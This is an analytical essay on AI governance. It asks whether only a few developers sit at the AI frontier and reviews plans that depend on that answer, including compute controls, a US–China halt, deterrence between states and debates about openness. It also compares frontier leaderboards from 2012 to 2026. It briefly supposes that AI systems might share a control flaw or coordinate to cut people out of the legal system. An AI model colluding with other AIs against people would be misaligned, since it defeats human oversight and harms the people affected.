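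Containment depends on relative strength, so the plan can work with a fair number of incautious actors as long as they are weak. Whether it can work with very many depends on how hard it is to defend against AI. Karnofsky allowed that dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if the world had put several times as many resources behind safe ones. The cautious actors would then have to prevent nearly every dangerous deployment, so the number of incautious actors would matter a great deal, even if each was small.

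He was worried about this number even on quite hopeful assumptions. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, he found the situation "pretty nerve-wracking", because so many players might try to build systems without putting in the 10%. If, for illustration, each player independently had a 5% chance of skipping the extra work, the chance that none would skip it would be 86% with three players, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. So even when almost every player is willing to do the extra work, that is enough protection only if there are few players.

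Karnofsky's plan depends partly on all four claims. For the first six months to two years, the companies that can train transformative AI must be few, or at least nearly all cautious. After that, the cautious companies must stay ahead for as long as incautious ones remain a threat. Their model weights must not leak, since Karnofsky noted that a thief could deploy a stolen model with little further effort. The coordination claim applies first to companies, which make deals with each other, and later to states, which do the monitoring. The plan begins with voluntary restraint, but Karnofsky thought that if all this failed, governments might have to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force.

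### The time that voluntary restraint buys

A voluntary agreement lasts only until an outsider catches up, so who signs matters more than how many do. Extending it requires persuading the fastest company still outside to sign. Suppose five companies would reach the danger threshold at months 0, 2, 5, 6 and 24. If the first three agree to stop, they gain six months. Persuading the slowest company to join as well adds nothing, but persuading the fourth instead adds eighteen months, because the only remaining outsider wouldn't reach the threshold until month 24.

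In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) roughly estimated that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They added that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so the estimates cover only the time an outsider would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Reaching anything catastrophic might take longer.

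A couple of years might be enough for Magma, but not for anyone who thinks the safety problem will take decades. This is one reason such people have turned to plans that do not require the outsider's consent.

### From scarce chips to licensed training runs

These plans depend on an argument about supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted in July 2025) gives a detailed version of it.

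1. The most capable systems come from the largest training runs. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would draw about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and hold tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time. It would take investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.
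2. Those runs need specialised chips, which are a tiny part of the chip industry. State-of-the-art AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could control them and leave ordinary electronics alone.
3. Very few companies can make the chips or the equipment behind them. Many steps in the supply chain have between one and three suppliers. By comparison, each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main export-control body for nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59. The key chip suppliers are also in five places that are friendly to one another: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.
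4. Whoever controls the supply can therefore attach conditions to it. A company that wants enough chips for a very large run must declare the run and accept inspection, and a government can refuse the run or cut off the company's chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) supported the first step with a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but weaker evidence that a dangerous model will always need a great deal of compute, because the compute needed for a given level of performance can fall while the correlation stays strong.

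If the four steps hold, the situation resembles the earlier case of forty companies with a single chip supplier. The number of developers who want to train models hardly matters, because even an outsider who would ruin a voluntary agreement has to buy from the same supplier as everyone else.

One uncooperative country with its own advanced chip industry could still ruin the plan by supplying every developer the others had turned away. Belfield thought this was unlikely to happen for a long time, since the present supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and he judged that China was years, if not decades, from a fully domestic one. A plan of this kind therefore needs the coordination claim to be true of chip-producing states, but not of developers, who can be numerous and hostile.

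Belfield also argued that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company must keep buying to compete, and soon falls behind if its supply is cut off. Cutting off supply works well for keeping a company away from the frontier, but less well for keeping it below a fixed danger threshold, because old chips can still do everything they could when new. A company cut off in 2026 might be uncompetitive by 2029 and still able to train a system that would have been alarming in 2026.

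### Regulation indexed to compute

Belfield proposed four institutions based on this argument. Inside each country, a regulator would pay special attention to any training run above a compute threshold, then commonly set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would have to notify the government of such runs, and might eventually need its approval both to start them and to release the resulting models. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise these rules and check that countries applied them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies might jointly carry out frontier training runs in a public-private partnership.

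Belfield expected regulators to deal with 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. A first registry of advanced chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips might report their own location, or need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working. The certificate would extend control to chips already sold, if they were made with the feature.

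Few companies are regulated partly because of how the rules are written. Belfield wrote that the compute threshold was intended to rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold will always leave few companies above it, which keeps the burden on industry low, but it means that the regulator covers the frontier systems even if others are more dangerous. The plan is sound as long as the dangerous runs are also the largest ones. Belfield acknowledged this dependence, writing that the scenarios would be much less motivating if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

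Chip controls also do little to stop someone who steals a finished model, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield therefore wanted strict security rules too. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels. A company at the third could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but states are harder to keep out. Belfield noted that no company had yet reached that level.

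So this plan needs the training claim, counted in companies, and the coordination claim, counted in the states that produce chips. It also needs the deployment claim, at least for models the regulator would not have allowed anyone to release. All three claims must hold for a long time. Belfield thought the institutions might take years or decades to build, and the atomic agency he took as a model needed thirteen years after its founding to agree on standard terms for inspections. He expected China to be left out at first, which is possible only because China is not among the five suppliers.

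### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues proposed a much stricter agreement in November 2025 to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. They think that could take decades, and they acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold in Belfield's plan. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present. The upper limit is deliberately below the amount of compute developers had already used. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, including R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal would let people keep using those models but limit further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

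To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an undeclared cluster of that size would have to run continuously for nearly two years to reach 10²⁴.

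This plan corrects the weakness of relying on old chips to become obsolete. Scher and colleagues argued that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. For the same reason, their threshold stays the same as hardware improves, and the agreement's technical body would be more likely to lower it than raise it.

They also proposed to restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. The number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with less than one H100 what had taken sixteen, and no inspector could find every such chip. The ban on research means that people have to be counted too. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute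 to this research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. That is far more than 5 or 10 companies, and knowledge is harder to track than chips.

This plan relies on the most demanding form of the coordination claim, in which states must coordinate. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues expected the two to bring in nearly everyone else through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has an unsettled diplomatic position, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. States that refused to join would be denied chips, and if one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

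By contrast, the plan does not depend on there being only a few companies at the frontier, because the agreement would stop all of them at the same line, even if two hundred were level when it began. The plan is also meant to make the number of actors who could train a dangerous system small, and to keep it small for decades. It does not assume the number would be small if those actors were left alone.

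But Scher and colleagues stressed that the agreement must begin before anyone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe when someone merely runs it. After that, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive. The agreement handles the deployment claim by trying to ensure that no system above the danger threshold exists to be deployed. If it began after the weights of a dangerous model became public, its limits on training would still be useful against worse systems but not against that one.

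The proposal also leaves the world's AI chips in existence so that people can keep using current systems. As a result, a country that openly broke the agreement could start a large training run quickly, leaving the others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues pointed out that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version as a compromise, hoping that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

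### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is sceptical of treaties that rest on trust. It argues that militaries want exactly the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, that each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret, and that states will break such treaties unless they are backed by a threat of force. This is a strong objection to voluntary pauses, but a weaker one to the MIRI proposal, which includes intrusive verification and an explicit threat to disrupt violators.

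Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe a standoff they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one superpower makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, whether they expect it to succeed or to lose control of its system. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes on data centres or power plants. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the major AI powers were already in roughly this position, and that it could postpone superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

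Deterrence of this kind works only on actors who have something to lose and can be found, so it is of little use against terrorists. The second part of the strategy is therefore to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium, licensing every sale and checking that the chips are where their owners claim. Developers would protect their weights and block malicious requests. Countries might also agree never to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can take back a public release.

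The two parts count different actors. The deterrence part counts superpowers, which must be few, fairly rational, and able to see and damage each other's largest projects. The part about terrorists counts every group that might misuse a model, and its deployment claim has to hold against all of them, but not between superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that securing weights against the most capable states was implausible and would greatly harm American AI companies, many of whose researchers are Chinese citizens. They aimed only to keep out terrorists and rogue insiders, so if China stole a model, it would set the United States back but not end the strategy.

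The standoff and the restrictions on access to models also have to last for different lengths of time. Hendrycks and colleagues did not mean the standoff to continue for decades, and expected it to encourage inspections and other forms of openness that would make it less dangerous. Access to a model that can help make a biological weapon would need to stay restricted until there were good defences against the weapon, however long that took.

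Like the chip plans, the standoff depends on AI development being large and conspicuous. Above-ground data centres are easy to see and hard to defend, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that building one underground would take three to five times as long. They suggested that automated inspections, designed to reveal only whether a site was following the rules, could help if development later needed less computing power or became less centralised. But if a dangerous training run fitted into a small, ordinary building, a rival might not know which site to inspect or sabotage, and deterrence could fail even if there were still only two superpowers.

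## Plans that expected or preferred many developers

Some writers on AI strategy expected many developers because they thought no single project could get far ahead of the rest. Others wanted many developers because they feared what one company or government would do with so much power. People often hold both views, but neither implies the other, since someone can expect many developers and prefer few, or the reverse.

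### Hanson's argument against a runaway project

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected both exchanges. ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very fast.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed, without becoming radically productive even at making tools. Hanson explained that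 most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought AI would be the same, because "intelligence" is just a name for being good at a great many mental tasks. A team and its rivals might each have thirty insights that the other lacked, but all of them would leak. Yudkowsky answered that an organisation can keep its insights secret if it accepts the drawbacks of secrecy, as the US National Security Agency does. He also thought AI designs would differ so much that one system could hardly use what another had learned. Hanson attributed such differences to researchers who cared more about publishing papers than building real systems, and he expected commercial developers to settle on common standards.

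In 2014 Hanson restated the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good software modules, so a project must improve a great many of them to become much better at innovating. Better software may help people write still better software, but this gives the project an advantage only if the effect is much stronger inside the project than outside. A secretive project also gives up the revenue from selling its improvements. Hanson compared the idea that a lone project could take over to the idea, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "industry" by himself and threaten the town square with it.

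Kokotajlo's model of hoarded innovations answers part of this, but only as long as the other projects go on publishing.

Hanson was partly right about how AI would work. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he admired Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. Modern language models learn largely from raw text, and Cyc contributed little to them. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already knew, and he expected accumulated knowledge and computing power to matter more than clever design. Those views fit modern language models rather well. But if computing power is what matters, the developers will be whoever can pay for it, and there may not be many of them.

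Hanson argues against one project outrunning the whole world, as in the first-mover effect, which doesn't count against the frontier claim. A few companies can dominate an industry without any of them being close to taking over the world, as with the two that make most of the world's large airliners.

### An ecosystem instead of a single firm

A more recent version of the argument is about money. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, one American company pulls ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. Some critics reply that such a company could not act alone. It would be unprofitable throughout the scenario, so it would have to keep raising money from investors, and it would depend on larger partners for computing power.

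The leading company would also need customers. In the revenue forecast behind the scenario, it charges $20,000 a month for a research agent while its rivals are less than a year behind, but competition would probably push that price down. To earn enough, the company would need other firms to adapt its models for existing businesses, and serving those customers would take computing power away from improving its AI. By 2026, a broader version of the argument held that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways for many minds to work together, and that the next one will too.

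All of this could be true with only one company at the frontier, so counting developers can miss some of the people who decide what a developer does, such as its investors and chip suppliers. These people can restrain a company only while it needs them, and the critics accept that it will need them less once superintelligence exists. Investors who want their money back may also push the company to move faster.

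### OpenAI's founding statement

The best-known call for spreading AI widely came in December 2015, when OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit. The announcement said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. By June 2026, the version on OpenAI's website, OpenAI (2015), read only "as possible", without "safely". The missing word matters because the original wording favoured spreading AI only as far as was safe.

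OpenAI planned to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, one of its two chairs, explained this in remarks reported by Elektor Magazine by saying that people can protect themselves against the occasional villain because most people are good. Similarly, he thought "many, many AIs" were far more likely to stop bad actors than one AI was to be a billion times more powerful than everything else. His preference for many AIs is much harder to defend if this prediction is wrong.

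On a later mission page, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised to spread AGI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible. A single company could keep that promise even if no one else had the technology, so the later aim is compatible with few projects in a way the original was not.

### Bostrom on openness

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom asked what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and published their ideas freely. He expected mostly good effects in the near term but worried about the race between developers in the long term. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the best.

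Having many rivals would make it hard for the leader to pause, for example if a finished AI needed six more months of work before its makers could control it. A large enough pool of rivals would probably include one willing to skip that work. The leader would also struggle to accept a handicap for safety. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can use it without falling behind, and then perhaps only for a while.

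Openness could also reduce enmity between developers, because those who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some idea of how far enmity would have to fall. With three teams, *µ* at 1 and enmity at one half, the risk of disaster is 33%. If openness doubles the number of teams and halves *µ*, the risk rises to 83%. Enmity would then have to fall to one eighth to bring the risk back to 33%.

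A promise to share would have to be very believable to do that. Bostrom noted that a project loses little by being open in its early years, since its old ideas would have spread anyway, so it could start open and close later. But a project that keeps the option of closing has not made a believable promise to share advanced AI.

He also doubted that openness would always prevent a small group from gaining power. In closed development, each group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large groups. If the ideas are public, the hardware is plentiful and only one insight is missing, a very small group might find it and get ahead of everyone else.

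### One Western project or several

More recently, some people have instead proposed combining the West's AGI projects into one. Forethought, a research organisation, analysed the idea in December 2024 and revised its analysis in March 2025. The analysis covers racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation might do some of that too, and competition can also push companies to look safer than their rivals. The effect on racing with China was less clear. Pooling American chips could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to slow down later. But China might centralise in response, and if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment. The effect on security was also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more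 government help, but it would be a more tempting target.

Forethought was more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would work more closely with the government. These changes would make a coup easier. The project's founders could build in checks and balances, but a powerful project could later ignore them, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good products to survive.

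Forethought's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that centralising is "probably net bad". It put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people do. Someone who puts that risk at 50% might accept much more concentrated power in return for modestly reducing it.

Forethought did not expect many projects. It agreed that rising training costs would reduce the number, but not necessarily to one. If each AGI project cost $100 billion and the successful ones divided $350 billion of revenue equally, three could cover their costs but four could not. The frontier claim would then be true, but Forethought could still object to merging the three into one.

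It also suggested ways to stop the leader from pulling too far ahead. One was to make the leader sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. There might still be only three companies at the frontier, but more actors could run powerful models. These sales would be safe only if the models were below the danger threshold or the buyers guarded them well.

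### More projects, more chances of disaster

One reply to Forethought is that each additional project is another draw from an urn of possible AIs, some safe and some not. If a single bad draw is enough for a catastrophe, there should be few draws, whatever the effects on racing. Suppose each project independently has a 2% chance of producing a catastrophic AI. The chance that at least one of *n* projects does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 6% for three projects and 45% for thirty.

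The independence of the projects' risks is doubtful, because projects copy each other's methods, and Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from the same code might all contain the same control flaw. The table shows how much independence matters if each project's risk stays at 2%.

| Source of each project's 2% risk | 1 project | 3 projects | 30 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate flaws | 2% | 6% | 45% |
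| About half from a flaw that all projects share | 2% | 4% | 27% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, a shared flaw makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but any failure would happen in every project at once, leaving no sound AIs to help.

The 2% may also change, since thirty close rivals would probably take less care than three. A merged project might train as many systems as its parts would have trained separately, and then the number of draws would hardly fall. If an early, safe AI could protect the world from later ones, the later draws would matter much less.

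The reply is also a stronger argument against having thirty projects than against having the handful Forethought had in mind. If there are three Western projects and one Chinese project, each with an independent risk of 2%, the total risk is about 8%. Merging the three Western projects lowers it to about 4%. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on how much it adds to the risk of a dictatorship, and nobody knows how to measure that.

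### Defence and the cost of safety

Plans with many developers rely on one bad AI not being enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case the urn argument fails. They need defence to keep up with attack, as in Yudkowsky's majoritarian scenario. Bostrom gave a biological example of how defence could fall behind. If engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protection stayed extremely expensive, someone in a world with many independent actors would eventually release one, by accident or on purpose, even if most actors had good intentions.

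Having many AIs also doesn't guarantee that any of them will protect people. The many competing members of our species did little for the other human species they once lived alongside. Bostrom thought a balance between AIs might work if a state was strong enough to make them obey the law. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he feared the AIs would coordinate to cut people out of the legal system.

These plans also need safe systems to compete with unsafe ones. Suppose safe AIs have 95% of the world's computing power and unsafe ones have 5%. If safe AIs are 10% slower, they still do about seventeen times as much work as the unsafe ones. If they are a hundred times slower, the unsafe ones do about five times as much work, and Altman's many good AIs are outmatched. Governments could require everyone to accept the slower systems, but they would have to enforce the rule on every developer able to build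 a fast one, which is harder when there are many developers.

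## Were only a few actors at the frontier?

The frontier claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that few actors are near the best capability of the day, which is roughly what an agreement among leading companies requires. The strong version is that a single actor is clearly ahead, which a pivotal act requires.

### Counting within a window

The number of actors at the frontier depends on how far behind the leader an actor can be and still count. If no lag is allowed, only the leader counts, barring ties. Increasing the allowed lag to three, six or twelve months can only add actors.

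Whether a developer counts as an actor in a window depends on when a rival first released a model that scored higher than the developer's best. If that was less than three months ago, the developer is within the three-month window. The table applies this test to the last day of 2025, using scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Developer | Best score | A rival first scored higher | Gap at the end of 2025 |
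|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 154.0 | Not yet | None |
| OpenAI | 152.0 | 18 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic | 149.9 | 7 August 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
| xAI | 147.4 | 7 August 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
| Alibaba | 145.3 | 16 April 2025 | 8½ months |
| Moonshot | 145.1 | 16 April 2025 | 8½ months |
| DeepSeek | 144.6 | 16 April 2025 | 8½ months |

One developer was at the frontier if no lag is allowed, two if the limit is three months, four if it is six months, and at least seven if it is twelve. Someone who says two companies were at the frontier that day and someone who says seven may therefore agree on the facts. Small differences in score can also change the gaps considerably. Half a point more would have put Anthropic six weeks behind instead of nearly five months, and Epoch AI's margin of error for Anthropic's model is about three points either way.

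All these gaps measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts these backward gaps with the forward gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader has gained a point a month, and a follower six points behind gains half a point a month. The backward gap is six months, but the forward gap is twelve. A leader deciding whether it can pause without losing its lead needs to know the forward gap, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

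### Declared AGI projects, 2008 to 2020

Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023. For the years when Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom were writing about the first project, the only figures are counts of projects trying to build AGI, and those came late. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

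Nearly all of this apparent growth came from better searching. The second survey added the business database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and tips from readers of the first. It found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, so the comparable count rose only from 70 to 72. The number of countries rose from 30 to 37, but the corrected figure for 2017 was 36. The country counts also include partners. The 72 projects had their headquarters in only 23 countries, and one of them, the Human Brain Project, was present in 19.

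These numbers show that more than a few groups were *trying* to build AGI. They are a poor measure of how many were near the frontier, because a project needed only that aim and some sign of work on it in the previous three years to be listed. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some seem to have been one person's hobby. Only four were large, with about 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic projects to simulate brains.

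The list also omitted groups that were near the frontier but had not declared AGI as their goal. Deep learning projects, which train large neural networks, were too numerous to survey one by one, so Fitzgerald and colleagues included only those that explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They therefore excluded Google Brain, which they classed as working on narrow AI. Yet Google researchers outside DeepMind had introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

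Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that assessing progress was beyond their scope and that size was at best a rough proxy for a project's capacity. They counted projects partly because of the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. With full enmity and *µ* set to 1, that model gives a 99% risk of disaster for 72 teams, 75% for the four large ones and 50% if the brain simulators are excluded from those four. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the teams' capabilities are spread evenly over a range, which does not fit a field of two big laboratories and dozens of tiny ones. But they show that the model's risk estimate depends heavily on which projects count as contenders.

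In 2020, it was not even clear what being close to AGI would involve. Levin and Maas noted in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that several dozen projects were pursuing it, but almost none of the top laboratories claimed to have a full engineering plan. No AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding, though five technology companies had research budgets of over $10 billion a year.

### The largest training runs, 2012 to 2023

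Training compute is a better guide to who was near the frontier, although it is only a proxy for capability. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies by their largest publicly announced training runs, their research papers, and how often the ten largest documented language models used their inventions.

Google's laboratories had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s. Counting companies gives one clear leader for that period, but counting research groups gives at least two. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company but had a good deal of independence until it merged with Google Brain in 2023, and Cottier and colleagues counted it separately. There isn't enough evidence to judge either version of the claim for the years before 2012.

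The leading developers were increasing their training compute faster than the rest of the field. OpenAI's and Meta's largest runs each grew about a million-fold in six years, while the average for notable AI systems grew about four thousand-fold. This gap helped keep the leading group small, but newcomers with enough money could still join it. OpenAI, founded in 2015, quickly matched the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, and a partnership with Microsoft helped it scale further. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by 2023 it had trained what was probably the third-largest model up to that time.

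By then OpenAI was in front. Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as Google's PaLM 2 and five times as much as Anthropic's Claude 2. If the window is measured in compute instead of months, three companies were within a factor of five of the largest run, and at least five, including Meta and Baidu, were within a factor of a hundred. Google was still ahead on inventions. The largest language models used its inventions about three times as often as OpenAI's.

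The weak version of the claim holds up well for 2020 to 2023. The strong version was true of OpenAI's training compute in 2023, but a 2018 plan that assumed Google would stay ahead would have been out of date by then.

### Changes of lead in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index, published frequent rankings in 2026. The January and February scores below come from two articles in The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the 27 October scores from its announcement of a new version of the index (2026), and the 28 October scores from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The tests changed during the year, so scores can be compared within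 a row and between the two October rows, but not across the whole table.

| Date in 2026 | First developer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 | Google, 48 |
| February | Google, 57 | Anthropic, 53 | OpenAI, 51 |
| 17 July | Anthropic, 60 | OpenAI, 59 | Moonshot, 57 |
| 27 October | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | Google, 50 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 |

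By 18 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's newest model came third with a score of 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The lead passed between companies at least five times between January and November. Google took it in February and then lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then overtook GPT-5.5, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Google led again on 28 October but lost the lead to Anthropic within three weeks.

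Even the largest leads were brief. Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June, four points ahead of the next model, but about a month later an OpenAI model was within one point of it.

Artificial Analysis said the frontier "opened up" in July, because the number of laboratories with a model scoring above 50 had risen from two to six in six weeks. But being at the frontier depends on distance from the leader, not on a fixed score. Measured that way, the group still grew, but only from one laboratory within three points of the top score in mid-June to three in mid-July. By late October, after the tests had changed, only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50.

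Changing the tests can be enough to move a company into or out of the leading group. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53. Four weeks later, on the new version of the index, they scored 50 and 57 respectively. Other benchmarks can also produce a different leader. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering.

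Membership of the leading group also changed during the year. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google still had no new flagship model, although co-founder Sergey Brin had joined a special team to improve its coding models. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind the two leaders, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. By the end of the month Google was back in the top three. It had presumably been working on the new model all along, so its seventh place understated how close it was to the leaders.

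On public evidence, the strong version of the frontier claim was false for most of 2026. The weak version was true with a narrow window, since the same three companies nearly always held the top places. It is much less convincing with a one-year window, which includes several more American and Chinese developers.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* suggests why clear leads appear and then vanish. A laboratory makes an advance, such as training models to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and copy it. If this is right, there may be one clear leader for a while after each advance, and anyone whose plan depends on having one would have to act during that time.

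### Whether followers with less compute can keep up

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the front of Epoch AI's index came from the United States. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) considered whether Chinese companies and developers of open models could catch up with the leading developers despite having much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap remains tenfold, so the followers need methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

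Followers could invent better algorithms. A shortage of chips encourages efficiency, but testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and some inventions work best at a large scale. Hiring doesn't obviously favour the followers either. Researchers move in both directions, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Followers can also copy the leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the rival made further progress. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

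Epoch AI considered *distillation*, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, more promising. It can work with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But distilled models perform much worse when they are much smaller than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

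Epoch AI guessed from this patchy evidence that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut the requirement by a factor of four, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold, leaving the follower close behind. Epoch AI expected the gap between the United States and China to narrow little over the next two or three years, but was much less sure about later years, when China might make more of its own chips.

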